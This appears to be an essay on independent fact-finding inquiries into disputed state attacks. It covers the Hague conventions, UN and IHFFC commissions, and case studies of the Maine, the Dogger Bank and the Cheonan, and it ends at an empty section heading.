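# Independent Investigation of Disputed Attacks and Its Effect on Escalation

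## What a fact-finding inquiry is and how it might affect escalation

When a state blames another for a serious attack and the accused state denies it, the two sides sometimes refer the dispute to a fact-finding inquiry, an investigation by a body that neither side controls alone. The inquiry ends in a report on what happened and sometimes on who did it. In the meantime, the victim's government has to decide what to do. Its public usually wants a response, its armed forces may lose an advantage by waiting, and its intelligence services may already have named a culprit. Attribution is the judgment of who carried out an attack or is responsible for it. An attribution is contested when the accused, or an audience that matters to the outcome, rejects it. Escalation means that either side moves to more severe measures, which range from sanctions and expelling diplomats to armed force.

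Denials are sometimes true. The real attacker may have staged a false flag, which is an attack made to look like someone else's work, or analysts may have made an honest mistake. A government can then punish the wrong party for a real attack, an error known as misidentification. An inquiry that exposed the error in time could prevent a needless war. Whether inquiries do prevent wars is a separate question from whether they find the truth or bring justice to victims, because an accurate report may come too late to prevent retaliation and a vague one may still calm a crisis.

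### Who did it, why, and whether a state answers for it

Arguments about an attack tend to confuse three questions. The first is who performed the act, and actor attribution is the finding that a particular person, organisation or AI agent did. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. The second question is why the actor did it, which is the causal explanation. The actor may have followed orders, made an error or, if it was an AI agent, pursued a goal of its own. The third is whether the act counts as the act of a state under the legal rules of state responsibility.

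Suppose fragments and radar tracks show that a coastal battery of country A sank a ship of country B with a missile. The wreckage would look the same whether the crew fired on orders from the capital or mistook the ship for something else. Under the law, a soldier's official acts generally count as the state's acts even when he exceeds his orders, so A can be responsible for an attack its leaders never wanted. If a militia that A merely funds had fired the missile, A's legal responsibility would depend on how closely A directed it, so A might not be responsible even if its leaders wanted the attack.

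The reason behind the act probably matters most for escalation, because a government that believes the act was an accident can accept an apology. But physical evidence helps least in establishing that reason.

An inquiry may not be free to examine all of this. Political bargaining usually determines its mandate, the written terms that set what it may examine and whether it may name a culprit. According to the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *HPCR Advanced Practitioner's Handbook on Commissions of Inquiry* (2015), diplomats usually settle the text, commissioners who had no part in drafting it then work out what it means, and they can lose credibility before they begin if the text is one-sided. Inquiries also differ in their standard of proof, or how sure investigators must be before they state a finding.

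### Who can set up an inquiry

The oldest general rules on commissions of inquiry come from the two peace conferences at The Hague. The 1899 version, which the UK government printed as *International Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1901), has six short articles on them. The second conference, held after the inquiry into the 1904 Dogger Bank incident, expanded these to twenty-eight.

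Under the Centre for International Law's text of the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1907), an inquiry is consent-based. A commission exists only if both sides sign a special agreement that defines the facts to examine and the commissioners' powers. Unless the parties agree otherwise, each side appoints two commissioners, only one of whom may be its own national or nominee to the Hague court's list, and the four choose a fifth. The commissioners must hear both sides, and they need permission from any state whose territory they want to inspect. They deliberate in secret, decide by majority and read their report at a public sitting. Article 35 confines the report to facts and leaves the parties "entire freedom as to the effect to be given to the statement".

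The drafters were cautious about how far inquiries should reach. Article 9 recommends a commission only for disputes "involving neither honour nor vital interests", and a deadly attack blamed on a foreign government will usually involve both. The parties promise to supply evidence only as fully as they "may think possible". No article on inquiries requires either side to stop preparing for war while the commissioners work. Article 7 of the same treaty, which covers mediation, expressly provides that accepting a mediator does not delay mobilisation unless the parties agree that it should.

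The UN Charter of 1945 gave the Security Council a power of a different kind. Under Article 34 the Council can investigate disputes and situations that may endanger international peace, whether or not the parties have asked for it. Braverman (2026), in *Fact-Finding in International Law*, calls this the only express authorisation of its kind and adds that it has fallen into disuse. Other UN bodies rely on implied powers, and they have used them far more. Braverman counts 79 mandates since 1963:

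| UN body | Mandates |
|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | 36 |
| Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights | 13 |
| Secretary-General | 10 |
| Security Council | 8 |
| Commission on Human Rights (replaced by the Council in 2006) | 7 |
| General Assembly | 5 |

### Calming a dispute and holding someone to account

Friedrich Martens, the Russian diplomat behind the Hague commissions, wanted them to search for the truth and to calm tempers. He thought they could do neither unless both governments bound themselves to take part. Modern UN commissions mostly operate without such a commitment. By Braverman's count, only 5 of the 79 mandates had the express consent of the state under investigation: Burundi in 1993, Togo and the Ivory Coast in 2000, Colombia in 2002 and Timor-Leste in 2006.

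The purpose of inquiries also changed. *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), a manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), presents commissions chiefly as a way to counter impunity by gathering evidence of violations, recommending remedies for victims and helping to bring perpetrators to account. A government that expects prosecutors to use the report has less reason to open its files than one that expects a private settlement.

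Becker (2023), in *Challenging Some Baseline Assumptions about the Evolution of International Commissions of Inquiry*, argues that this contrast is overdrawn. Inquiry bodies dealt with questions of international law long before the 1990s, he says, and some of them pursued accountability and investigated atrocities. He thinks that talk of a sudden "turn to inquiry" after the Cold War neglects much earlier practice. His survey covers the Bryan treaties, the League of Nations and inquiries by international organisations between 1945 and 1991. Some modern commissions don't fit the contrast neatly either, since OHCHR credits them with helping to settle conflicts politically.

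Becker is persuasive about what inquiries have examined, but his objection does not apply to the consent figures, and consent bears most directly on escalation. The figures are also limited because many of the 79 mandates concern abuses inside one country, so they show little about how a state that denies attacking a neighbour would treat an inquiry into the attack.

### The Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission

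One standing body, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC), still follows the older model. States created it through Article 90 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims. Its fifteen members can investigate alleged serious violations of those treaties and offer "good offices", meaning a third party's diplomatic help, to restore respect for the rules. If two warring states have both accepted the Commission's competence in advance, either can start an inquiry alone. Otherwise the Commission needs the consent of the parties concerned. It keeps its findings confidential unless all the parties to the conflict ask for publication. In a recent statement to the UN, the IHFFC said that 78 of the Protocol's 175 parties had accepted its competence.

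Nobody used the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission for a quarter of a century. Charles Garraway, a former member, explains in the Lieber Institute's *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and Gaza* (2024) that it was set up only in 1991, just as governments were turning from peacebuilding to accountability, and that its confidential work was poorly suited to this new priority. During those years, no war broke out between two states that had both accepted the Commission, and states that hadn't accepted it turned down its offers. Cristina Azzarello and Matthieu Niederhauser, writing on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog in 2018, add that governments did not want the facts exposed.

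The Commission's first activation followed an explosion on 23 April 2017 near Pryshyb, in a part of Ukraine's Luhansk province outside government control. The explosion wrecked an armoured vehicle belonging to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) monitoring mission, killing a paramedic and injuring two colleagues. Ukrainian prosecutors treated it as terrorism. Within days, the OSCE's Permanent Council called for a swift and impartial investigation and demanded that those responsible answer for the act (OSCE, 2017). The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Report* records that Austria, which then chaired the OSCE, suggested using the Commission's good offices.

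The investigators examined the vehicle and the site, interviewed witnesses and studied the injuries. In the OSCE's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation*, they concluded, with what they called reasonable probability, that the vehicle had hit a Russian-made anti-tank mine. Someone had probably laid it only a day or two earlier. They thought the monitors were an unlikely target, because the mission seldom used the track and had planned the patrol late, and there was little opportunity to lay mines during the patrol. The recent mining of a road known for civilian traffic still violated the laws of war. The investigators did not name a culprit, and the OSCE noted that criminal responsibility was outside their mandate. The investigators also warned that evidence might have decayed before they reached the site. The OSCE published the summary four and a half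 months after the blast.

Braverman credits the investigation with easing tensions between the OSCE, Russia and Ukraine, allowing the monitors to continue working, and opening private talks about mines. This would be an effect on escalation, but she had no access to the confidential report and cites no record of the talks. It is easier to accept that the investigation gave the OSCE a reason to stay by finding that the OSCE was probably not the target.

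The investigation's legal basis was also uncertain. No party to the war had requested it, so the Commission classed it as good offices, although the work was plainly fact-finding. Braverman defends this reading of Article 90 but concedes that the Commission's own rules and the drafting history count against it. She also treats Russia as a state that had not accepted the Commission, yet her notes date Russia's withdrawal to 2019. If that date is right, both countries' acceptances were in force in 2017, but neither country used the formal procedure.

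Poland triggered the second activation. On 1 April 2024 Israeli missiles killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, including a Polish citizen. Israel's military said that its forces had mistaken an aid worker for a gunman, and it dismissed two officers. Poland accepted the Commission's offer of good offices that month and signed a memorandum in June. According to the Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025), Poland received a confidential report on 18 October 2024. The dispute continued, and Poland summoned the Israeli ambassador after learning in August 2026 that Israel's military authorities had discontinued their own investigation, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026).

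Both cases are weak tests of whether an inquiry affects escalation. Nobody disputed who had fired on the convoy in Gaza, and the party that asked for the investigation was not considering military retaliation in either case.

### How an inquiry could slow a crisis or feed it

The simplest way an inquiry might reduce escalation is by taking time. Investigators need weeks to reach a site, test fragments and question witnesses, and a government that has promised to wait for them can explain the delay to a public that wants immediate action. Meanwhile, anger may cool and intelligence analysts may revise their first reports. This depends on the government not retaliating during the inquiry, which the Hague rules never required.

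New information can help too, if it points to an accident or a third party. But an inquiry can also make a strike more likely, depending on how sure a government must be before it acts. Suppose a government is 70 percent sure of its neighbour's guilt and would strike at anything above 60 percent (the numbers are invented). Without an inquiry, it strikes. If it waits for an inquiry that is always right and that it believes, it will strike in seven cases out of ten, provided that 70 percent was a fair reading of the evidence. A more careful government, equally suspicious, would strike only above 80 percent. It does nothing without an inquiry, but with the same inquiry it also strikes in seven cases out of ten.

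An inquiry can also help governments back down without humiliation. An outside finding lets a leader who has publicly accused a neighbour soften the charge without admitting that he spoke too soon. It lets the accused government apologise or pay compensation out of respect for the commissioners' work, without appearing to give in to a threat. The Hague rule that reports are not binding makes this easier, because each government can decide for itself what the facts require. Confidentiality serves a similar purpose. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* describes the Commission's process as a way to limit and defuse accusations between warring parties.

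Publicity can also make escalation more likely. While it is unclear who is to blame, a cautious leader can let an attack pass. Once an independent body confirms the accused's guilt, the leader loses that excuse, and one who promised to act on the findings must strike or look weak. The accused may also harden its position, reject the report and denounce the investigators. Lesch (2023) observes in *Contested Facts* that fact-finding missions sometimes fuel the disputes they were meant to clarify and damage the authority of the organisations that sent them.

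Finally, delay also helps a guilty party, which can use the weeks of an inquiry to disperse its forces, clean up the site, coach witnesses or prepare a second attack. An accuser who expects this has a reason to retaliate before the investigators arrive, so proposing an inquiry could make retaliation come sooner.

### The selection effect

These possibilities are hard to tell apart using historical cases because inquiries do not happen at random. States may agree to them mainly when they already want to avoid war, and this selection effect would distort any comparison between disputes with and without an inquiry.

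Inquiries can appear to reduce the risk of war greatly even when they have no effect, if the governments that agree to them already want peace. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, both governments want peace in 50, and the risk of war in each is 5 percent. In the other 50, at least one government is ready to fight, and the risk is 40 percent. If only the peaceful pairs agree to inquiries, and the inquiries have no effect, war would still be eight times as common where no inquiry took place, and an observer might well credit the inquiries for the difference.

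Under the 1907 Hague Convention, an inquiry required the agreement of both states, and Article 9 steered them away from inquiries into disputes over honour or vital interests, which are the most likely to end in war. The disputes that reached an inquiry therefore tended to be less likely to end in war to begin with, so a peaceful outcome is weak evidence that the inquiry kept the peace.

With the UN's commissions the bias probably runs in the other direction, because UN bodies set them up without consent, often for what OHCHR calls some of the most serious situations in the world. Continued violence after such a commission reports does not show that the commission failed, since the violence might have been worse without it. Refusals are also hard to interpret. A guilty government has an obvious motive to keep investigators out, but an innocent one may also refuse because it distrusts their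 mandate or has unrelated secrets near the site.

Some evidence is less affected by this problem. Researchers can use the order of events to tell whether a government waited for investigators or struck before they reported, and records of its deliberations to tell whether the prospect of a finding changed anyone's mind. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose which respondents read an independent finding, so people who already want peace are no more likely to be given one. However, the respondents are mostly members of the public, who do not have to decide whether to order a strike.

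## The Maine in 1898 and the Dogger Bank in 1904

The American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour on the night of 15 February 1898. The American and Spanish navies investigated separately and came to opposite conclusions, and ten weeks after the explosion the two countries were at war. On the night of 21 October 1904 a Russian squadron fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, killing two men. Admirals from five countries investigated the incident together, and Britain and Russia stayed at peace. The joint inquiry may not explain the different outcome, because the two disputes also differed in what the governments wanted from each other and in what they disagreed about.

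### Two inquiries into the Maine

The Maine had gone to Havana in January to protect American interests while Cuban rebels fought Spanish rule. The explosion killed 266 of her crew of 354, according to *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* by Rickover (1976), an American admiral who reopened the case. Few people in Washington suspected Spain at first. An American newspaper from that week, held in the DigitalNC archive, reported that the president and his cabinet had almost no doubt that the explosion was an accident.

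Spanish naval officers in Havana opened an inquiry while the Maine was still burning. On 18 February Spain asked for a joint examination of the wreck. The United States replied the next day that it would investigate alone but would help the Spanish with their own inquiry. Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, had argued to President William McKinley that the American public would never accept a joint investigation, and Rickover thinks he was probably right. International law did not require the two governments to work together.

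Neither inquiry was impartial. The Spanish authorities believed they had to prove an accident, and their investigator, Captain Pedro del Peral, reached that conclusion by 20 February, the day before the American court first sat. He relied mainly on three officers who had circled the wreck in a small boat. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Extract from the Report of the Spanish Commission on the Maine Catastrophe* summarises Spain's later, fuller case. It reports that witnesses near the ship noticed only one explosion and no column of water, that the harbour was still full of live fish although blasting there usually killed some, and that the tears in the ship's sides pointed outwards.

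The Spanish investigators admitted that they had not examined the inside of the Maine. They said this was partly because they respected American jurisdiction over the ship and partly because the Americans refused to cooperate. The Maine's commander, Captain Charles Sigsbee, had let them watch a few early dives and had given them some plans of the ship, but McKinley told Congress that they had enjoyed "the fullest opportunity" to investigate.

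The American court consisted of three naval officers under Captain William Sampson and met behind closed doors. An accident on board would have reflected badly on the navy and on Sigsbee, who had the right to attend the sessions and question witnesses. The officer who presented the evidence had once been second in command of the Maine. Sigsbee and his officers testified that the crew had followed every rule on storing coal, paint and ammunition, and the court believed them, leaving a cause outside the ship as the remaining explanation.

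The wreck seemed to confirm this. The divers worked in filthy water they could barely see through, and a young officer trained in naval architecture pieced together what they had felt and seen. They found that the keel had buckled upwards into an inverted V about 59 feet from the bow. The court decided that only a mine could have done this, and that the mine had set off the magazines, where the ship's gunpowder was stored.

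The court treated only one witness as an expert on underwater explosions, an officer whose ship happened to be at Havana. He found it difficult to believe that a magazine explosion alone had bent the keel, but he wasn't sure that a mine could have set off the magazines. The court did not call Charles Munroe, a leading authority on explosives who had offered his help. Its members signed their findings on 21 March, blaming a mine but saying they had no evidence of who was responsible for it.

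### From the finding to war

The American inquiry kept the crisis from escalating for a while. Rickover judged that McKinley could seek a settlement short of war only while the court was deliberating. The White House released the findings on 28 March, 41 days after the explosion, and Congress declared war 28 days after that.

But both countries used the time to prepare. Congress voted unanimously on 8 and 9 March to spend $50 million on defence. Spanish torpedo boats were getting ready to cross the Atlantic. On 16 March a naval planning board that included Roosevelt asked for the findings at once, because war would be easier before the boats arrived. McKinley refused to treat the boats as a reason to fight, and Sampson refused to rush.

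The court also kept its secrets poorly. Long recorded on 28 February, in *Journal of Secretary of the Navy John D. Long*, that Fitzhugh Lee, the American consul general in Havana, was sure the Spanish government had no part in the disaster and almost as sure that a mine had caused it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's edition of his letters, Lee later told Congress that he had talked with the court's officers every day of the hearings. McKinley therefore had a month's warning of the verdict, and his advisers' best information was that the Spanish government had not ordered an attack.

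He nevertheless used the verdict to pressure Spain. On 20 March the State Department told its minister in Madrid that the court would report a mine, and that Spain could still settle the matter peacefully if it acted promptly. By 28 March the American terms for peace included independence for Cuba, which no finding about the ship could have delivered. Rickover thinks war was almost inevitable from then on.

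According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay* on the documents, the demand for action became overwhelming once the court had found sabotage, even though it avoided blaming Spain. In his message to Congress on 11 April, McKinley argued that the loss of the ship proved that Spain could not keep a visiting warship safe in its own port. By that reasoning, Spain was answerable whoever had laid the mine, even if Cuban rebels had done it to bring the Americans into the war.

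According to an April 1898 press report in Utah Digital Newspapers, Spain's minister in Washington sent a note that announced an armistice in Cuba and repeated Spain's offer to let experts chosen by the maritime powers determine the cause of the explosion. McKinley mentioned the offer in his message to Congress on 11 April and said he had not replied. Two days later the House of Representatives voted 311 to 6 to let him use force in Cuba, and the Senate vote was 42 to 35. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!* gives these figures and adds that most political and military leaders did not think it plausible that Spain had blown up the ship.

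The finding helped the case for war but did not persuade American leaders that Spain was guilty. McKinley had been pressing Spain to end the fighting in Cuba since 1897, and he might have gone to war over the island even if the Maine had never exploded. Rickover believes that a better inquiry would have found either an internal explosion or an unknown cause, and that either result might have calmed people down, though he calls the chance of avoiding war slim. A joint inquiry might not have prevented war either, because Spain could have accepted any verdict on the ship and still refused to give up Cuba.

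### What later engineers made of the wreck

American engineers examined the Maine properly in 1911, when they built a watertight wall around the wreck and pumped out the water. The US government asked Spain informally about sending a representative, but Spain did not want to reopen the matter. A second naval board then rejected the first board's main evidence, the buckled keel, because gases from the burning powder in the magazines could have caused it. The second board still blamed a mine, but placed it about 45 feet further back, where a section of the bottom plating had folded inwards.

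In the 1970s Rickover asked two navy specialists, Ib Hansen and Robert Price, to study the photographs from 1911. They calculated from the damage that 10,000 to 20,000 pounds of powder had exploded. A magazine holding about 11,000 pounds lay at the centre of the blast. A typical Spanish mine against the hull there would have mangled the plating over an area 15 to 25 feet across and probably broken the keel. The folded plate was smooth and the keel at that point was whole, so Hansen and Price thought the blast inside the ship or the inrush of water had bent the plate. They attributed the inverted V to the sinking, when the front of the ship rolled over while the rear went down, bending the keel between them upwards.

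They thought the most likely cause was a fire in a coal bunker next to the magazine. Coal of that kind could ignite by itself and smoulder without visible smoke, and nobody had inspected the bunker for nearly twelve hours. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine* records that some historians disagree because they doubt that the crew could have missed such a fire, although the evidence for a mine remains thin. The cause is still unsettled. The 1898 court's reasoning is in greater doubt, because the board that saw the same keel out of the water thought that no mine had bent it. Rickover doubts that the navy would have blamed a mine if the ship had blown up in an American port.

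### The shooting on the Dogger Bank

In October 1904, eight months into Russia's war with Japan, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky was taking a Russian fleet from the Baltic to the Far East. Russian agents had warned him that Japanese torpedo boats might be waiting in European waters. These were small, fast craft that could sink a battleship at night. In *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*, Choate (1905) forwarded to Washington the report of the five admirals who later investigated, which describes the night's events in detail.

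The trouble began when a Russian transport, the Kamchatka, fell behind with engine damage. At about eight in the evening of 21 October, she fired on a Swedish ship and some other vessels. Her captain then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking him from all sides. Rozhestvensky worked out that the attackers could reach his own division at around one in the morning and told his ships to keep a sharper watch.

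At about that hour Rozhestvensky's ships passed some thirty steam trawlers from Hull, which were fishing with their lights on. Another Russian division had already met the trawlers, turned a searchlight on the nearest boats, seen that they were harmless and sailed on. Rozhestvensky's officers, who were expecting an attack, saw a green rocket, the fishermen's signal for which way to trawl. Then the lookouts spotted an unlit vessel about two nautical miles off, which seemed to be heading straight for them. In the searchlight they took it for a torpedo boat at high speed, and the admiral ordered his ships to open fire.

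Seconds later the flagship swerved to avoid a boat that turned out to be a trawler. Rozhestvensky signalled his ships not to fire on trawlers. But his lookouts thought they saw a second attacker on the other side. Every ship was also sweeping the sea with its own searchlight, so the gunners could no longer tell which targets he meant. The firing lasted ten to twelve minutes. It killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler and damaged five more. The Russians also hit one of their own cruisers, the Aurora. The squadron then sailed on without stopping to help.

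### The agreement to inquire

The news caused fury in Britain. The Royal Navy readied its fleets, and British cruisers shadowed the Russians to the Spanish port of Vigo, where Rozhestvensky arrived on 26 October. Tsar Nicholas II had already sent his regrets, but the Russian government stood by the admiral's account that torpedo boats had attacked him. Both governments knew that Russian guns had killed the fishermen, but they disagreed about why. The British government wanted the officers punished, so it could not easily accept that they had fired in self-defence.

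France suggested an inquiry under the Hague rules of 1899, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, and both sides agreed. The British prime minister, Arthur Balfour, announced the agreement in a speech on 28 October, six days after the shooting. The Russian squadron sailed from Vigo on 1 November and left several officers behind to give evidence.

The two governments took nearly four more weeks to agree on the formal terms. In the *Declaration Between the United Kingdom and Russia* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1904), signed at St Petersburg on 25 November, they asked a commission to report on all the circumstances, particularly where the responsibility lay and what "degree of blame" attached to anyone found responsible. This mandate went well beyond the Hague rules, which limited commissions to questions of fact. *International Commissions of Inquiry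 and the North Sea Incident*, which proposes the commission as a model for modern cases, states that it also had explicit authority over punishment, but the declaration's eight articles do not mention punishment.

The same clause covered the subjects of "other countries", so both governments could agree to it without changing their accounts. Russia could argue before the commission that Japanese boats had been at the scene, and Britain could sign without accepting that claim.

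Britain, Russia, France and the United States each chose one senior naval officer. These four were to pick a fifth, and if they could not agree, the emperor of Austria would be invited to name him. The members were Sir Lewis Beaumont for Britain, Fyodor Dubasov for Russia, Ernest Fournier for France, Charles Davis for the United States and Hermann von Spaun of Austria-Hungary. A majority could decide any question, but all five had to sign the report.

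The commission met in Paris and set its own procedure. Each government had a legal adviser and an agent taking part, so the hearings resembled a trial. The commissioners took evidence from the fishermen, who agreed that they had shown the proper lights, and from men who had been on the Russian ships.

### What the admirals found

The commissioners finished on 26 February 1905, about four months after the shooting. They recorded how much support each of their main conclusions had.

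| Conclusion | Support |
|---|---|
| The fishing boats committed no hostile act | Unanimous |
| Rozhestvensky did all he could to protect vessels that he recognised as trawlers | Unanimous |
| There was enough uncertainty about the danger to justify his sailing on afterwards | Unanimous |
| His standing orders on opening fire were not excessive in wartime | Majority |
| There were no torpedo boats among the trawlers or near them | Majority |
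| He was responsible for the order to fire and for its results | Majority |
| Opening fire was not justifiable | Majority |
| The firing on the starboard side went on longer than necessary | Majority |
| It was regrettable that he did not tell nearby authorities that the trawlers needed help | Majority |

Dubasov dissented, still convinced that suspicious vessels had approached the squadron with hostile intent and provoked the fire. The others raised the possibility that the Russians had mistaken their own ship, the Aurora, seen from behind and apparently without lights, for the first "torpedo boat" and fired on it. They said they did not have enough information to explain why the firing on the port side continued.

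The declaration had asked the commissioners to state a degree of blame, but they never did, saying that their account made the question of responsibility clear enough. Although they had found the admiral's order to fire unjustified, they declared in the last paragraph that nothing in their findings cast "any discredit upon the military qualities or the humanity" of the admiral or his men. This let the tsar accept the findings without disowning an admiral who was still on his way to fight Japan. Russia accepted them and paid about $300,000 in damages, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

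### Whether the agreement or the finding calmed the crisis

The commission's admirers have long credited it with preventing a war between Britain and Russia, and The Conversation's *Churkin's promise* notes that people thought so at the time. If the commission did prevent a war, its report can have played little part, because Rozhestvensky's squadron had left European waters months before the commissioners signed it.

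Judging by the dates, the danger was greatest in the last ten days of October, when the Royal Navy was shadowing the Russian squadron and the British public wanted its officers punished. The two governments reached their agreement in principle on 28 October, before any commissioner had been named or a mandate written. Some risk remained until the Russians sailed from Vigo on 1 November, because British ships were close by and the governments had not yet settled which officers would stay. The declaration of 25 November put into legal form the agreement that had already allowed the squadron to continue its voyage.

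*The North Sea Outrage*, a 1905 newspaper account in Papers Past, both supports and complicates this order of events. While the commissioners were still at work, someone published a forecast of their verdict that British readers thought grossly unfair to their side. The writer judged the public mood to be almost as dangerous as in the first days after the shooting. This implies that the anger had been worst in those first days and had eased before there was any finding, but it also shows that a bad finding could have brought the anger back. The writer also reports that people freely admitted that Britain was bound by the result, though no article of the declaration said so. One press report is weak evidence of what ministers would have done, but it suggests that the agreement was restraining the British public even when the expected verdict enraged them.

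The most obvious of the other explanations for the peace is that Russia was in no position to fight a second war. Its fleet was on its way to relieve its forces in the Far East, and a fight with the Royal Navy would have ended the voyage in the Atlantic. This explains why Russia made concessions but not why Britain let the squadron leave, since Russia's weakness was, if anything, a reason for Britain to press harder.

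Britain had its own reasons to hold back. It had been allied with Japan since 1902, but the alliance required it to fight only if a second power joined Russia, and none had. France was Russia's ally and had settled its colonial disputes with Britain in April 1904, so a war between Britain and Russia would have forced it to choose between them. This gave the French a strong motive to suggest the inquiry and the British a strong motive to accept. The case therefore also shows the selection effect, since these governments already had reasons to avoid war when they turned to an inquiry.

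Compensation is a weaker alternative explanation for why the crisis did not escalate. Russia paid only after the report, and money alone did not meet Britain's demand that someone be held responsible for the shooting. An early promise to pay probably helped, but it left open whether the officers had acted in self-defence. Britain could hardly drop that question in October 1904, or Russia concede it while the admiral was at sea, but the inquiry let both governments postpone it for four months.

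Britain and Russia would probably have avoided war anyway, but the agreement to inquire made this easier and quicker. This suggests that the agreement mattered more than the result, though both governments still had to find the result acceptable. Spain's offers in 1898 could have produced a similar delay. However, Britain wanted only satisfaction from Russia for the shooting, whereas McKinley wanted Spain to end its war in Cuba and had less use for an inquiry that would postpone the larger dispute. Few governments have since followed the British and Russian example. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry* counts only five such commissions under its administration since 1899.

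## The Cheonan and flight MH17: inquiries led by the injured side

The Dogger Bank commission gave the accused state a seat and a vote. When the South Korean warship Cheonan sank in 2010 and Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 came down over Ukraine in 2014, countries that had lost citizens led the inquiries and invited foreign partners. This way, the injured side doesn't have to bargain over a mandate with the state it suspects. But the accused state has promised nothing, and North Korea and Russia both rejected the findings.

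### Who investigated the Cheonan

The South Korean corvette Cheonan broke apart and sank off Baengnyeong Island, near the disputed sea border between the two Koreas, on the evening of 26 March 2010. Forty-six of her 104 crew died. The United Nations Command's *Special investigation of the sinking of the Republic of Korea ship Cheonan* (2010) reports that about an hour and forty minutes later, another South Korean warship fired 133 rounds at a fast-moving radar contact that turned out to be birds. The Command is the American-led force that fought for the South in the Korean War and still oversees the 1953 armistice.

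South Korea set up a Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group within a week of the sinking. President Lee Myung-bak said on 5 April that its findings would have to satisfy the international community as well as South Koreans. The group's *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS "Cheonan"* (2010), a five-page statement issued on 20 May, lists 50 South Korean members: 25 from expert agencies, 22 military specialists and three people recommended by the National Assembly. Another 24 experts came from the United States, Australia, Britain and Sweden. Stars and Stripes, the American military newspaper, counted 15 Americans among them.

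These experts studied how the ship sank, while a separate intelligence task force, at work since 4 May, studied who had sunk it. The group's statement lists the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain as members of the task force, but not Sweden, the only foreign participant that was not an American ally. According to the United Nations Command, New Zealand also took part in the intelligence work, although the statement does not list it.

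McGlynn argues in *Politics in Command* that the organisers brought in countries that had fought North Korea to endorse the charge against it, and pushed Sweden aside. A simpler explanation is that the foreign members, with New Zealand included, were exactly the "Five Eyes", the five English-speaking countries that routinely share secret intelligence. Either way, Sweden, the foreign participant with the best claim to neutrality, helped to identify the weapon but did not vouch for the finding on who had fired it.

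### The evidence for a North Korean torpedo

The investigators began with 15 possible causes, including a collision, metal fatigue and an exploding fuel tank. They ruled out 13, which left a moored mine or a torpedo that had exploded beneath the keel without touching it. An explosion of this kind hits the hull with a shock wave and then with an expanding bubble of gas, which can break the keel.

The damage fitted this pattern. The keel had bent upwards, some wires had snapped without a trace of heat, and the dead sailors had fractures but no burns or fragment wounds. Eleven monitoring stations recorded two pulses of very low-frequency sound 1.1 seconds apart, which the Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group attributed to the shock wave and the bubble. It estimated from simulations that 200 to 300 kilograms of explosive had gone off six to nine metres down, about three metres to the left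 of the gas turbine room.

None of this showed whose weapon it was. On 15 May, trawlers dragging a special net brought up propellers, a motor and a steering section from near the site of the explosion. The group reported that the parts matched drawings of the CHT-02D torpedo in brochures that North Korea had given to foreign buyers. A Korean inscription meaning "No. 1" resembled the marking on a North Korean torpedo the South had obtained earlier. The task force added that a few small submarines and a support ship had left a North Korean base two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it. It said that all other submarines in the region were in or near their home ports.

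Other people could inspect the torpedo parts, but the claim about the submarines depended largely on classified intelligence. The parts were found only five days before the announcement, and officials mistakenly displayed the drawing of a different torpedo beside them. North Korea objected that it engraves serial numbers by machine. A scientist at the University of Manitoba disputed that a residue on the hull was the aluminium oxide that such an explosion produces, and South Korea's defence ministry answered that the explosion would leave a non-crystalline form of it. The essay *Rush to Judgment* urged South Korea to restart the investigation with a new team. The investigators replied in *Response to “Rush to Judgment”* (2010), published by the Nautilus Institute.

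These objections weaken the chemical evidence more than the conclusion. Anyone who rejects the torpedo explanation has to argue that the parts found on the seabed were planted or came from another firing. Later papers on the seismic record proposed two incompatible causes, an abandoned South Korean mine and a collision with a large submarine. A North Korean torpedo remains the best explanation, though the public evidence is stronger on who made the weapon than on who fired it.

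### The inspectors North Korea offered to send

On the morning of 20 May, the day of the announcement, the North Korean military told the South's defence minister that it would send an "inspection group" to examine the evidence. The United Nations Command records the exchange in a footnote. South Korea replied the next day that the matter belonged to the armistice machinery and that the North would have to respond through it. On 22 May the North refused, calling the sinking a "North-South issue" and saying the armistice commission had become "nothing more than a name". It had boycotted the commission since 1994, when a South Korean general became the other side's senior member.

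Each side therefore offered a form of examination that the other had already rejected. Direct inspection would have made the North an equal party to the inquiry, whereas the armistice route would have treated it as a suspected violator. Admitting the inspectors would probably not have changed North Korea's position, since it had denied any involvement in April and its own officers were unlikely to confirm the charge. But because the South refused them, it could no longer tell other audiences that the North had seen the evidence and failed to answer it.

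The Command carried out its own investigation between 21 and 27 May, relying mostly on briefings and documents from the South Korean and American investigators. It required "clear and convincing" evidence and decided that the case met the higher standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Officers from Sweden, Switzerland and Poland observed the work for the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which the armistice had created. They found it objective and professional and agreed that somebody had violated the armistice. But the team excluded them from its intelligence briefing and gave them edited versions, and they asked for the same access as the countries with troops in the Command. The neutral observers, like the Swedish experts, therefore saw least of the evidence on who had fired the torpedo.

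### Russia, the South Korean public and the Security Council

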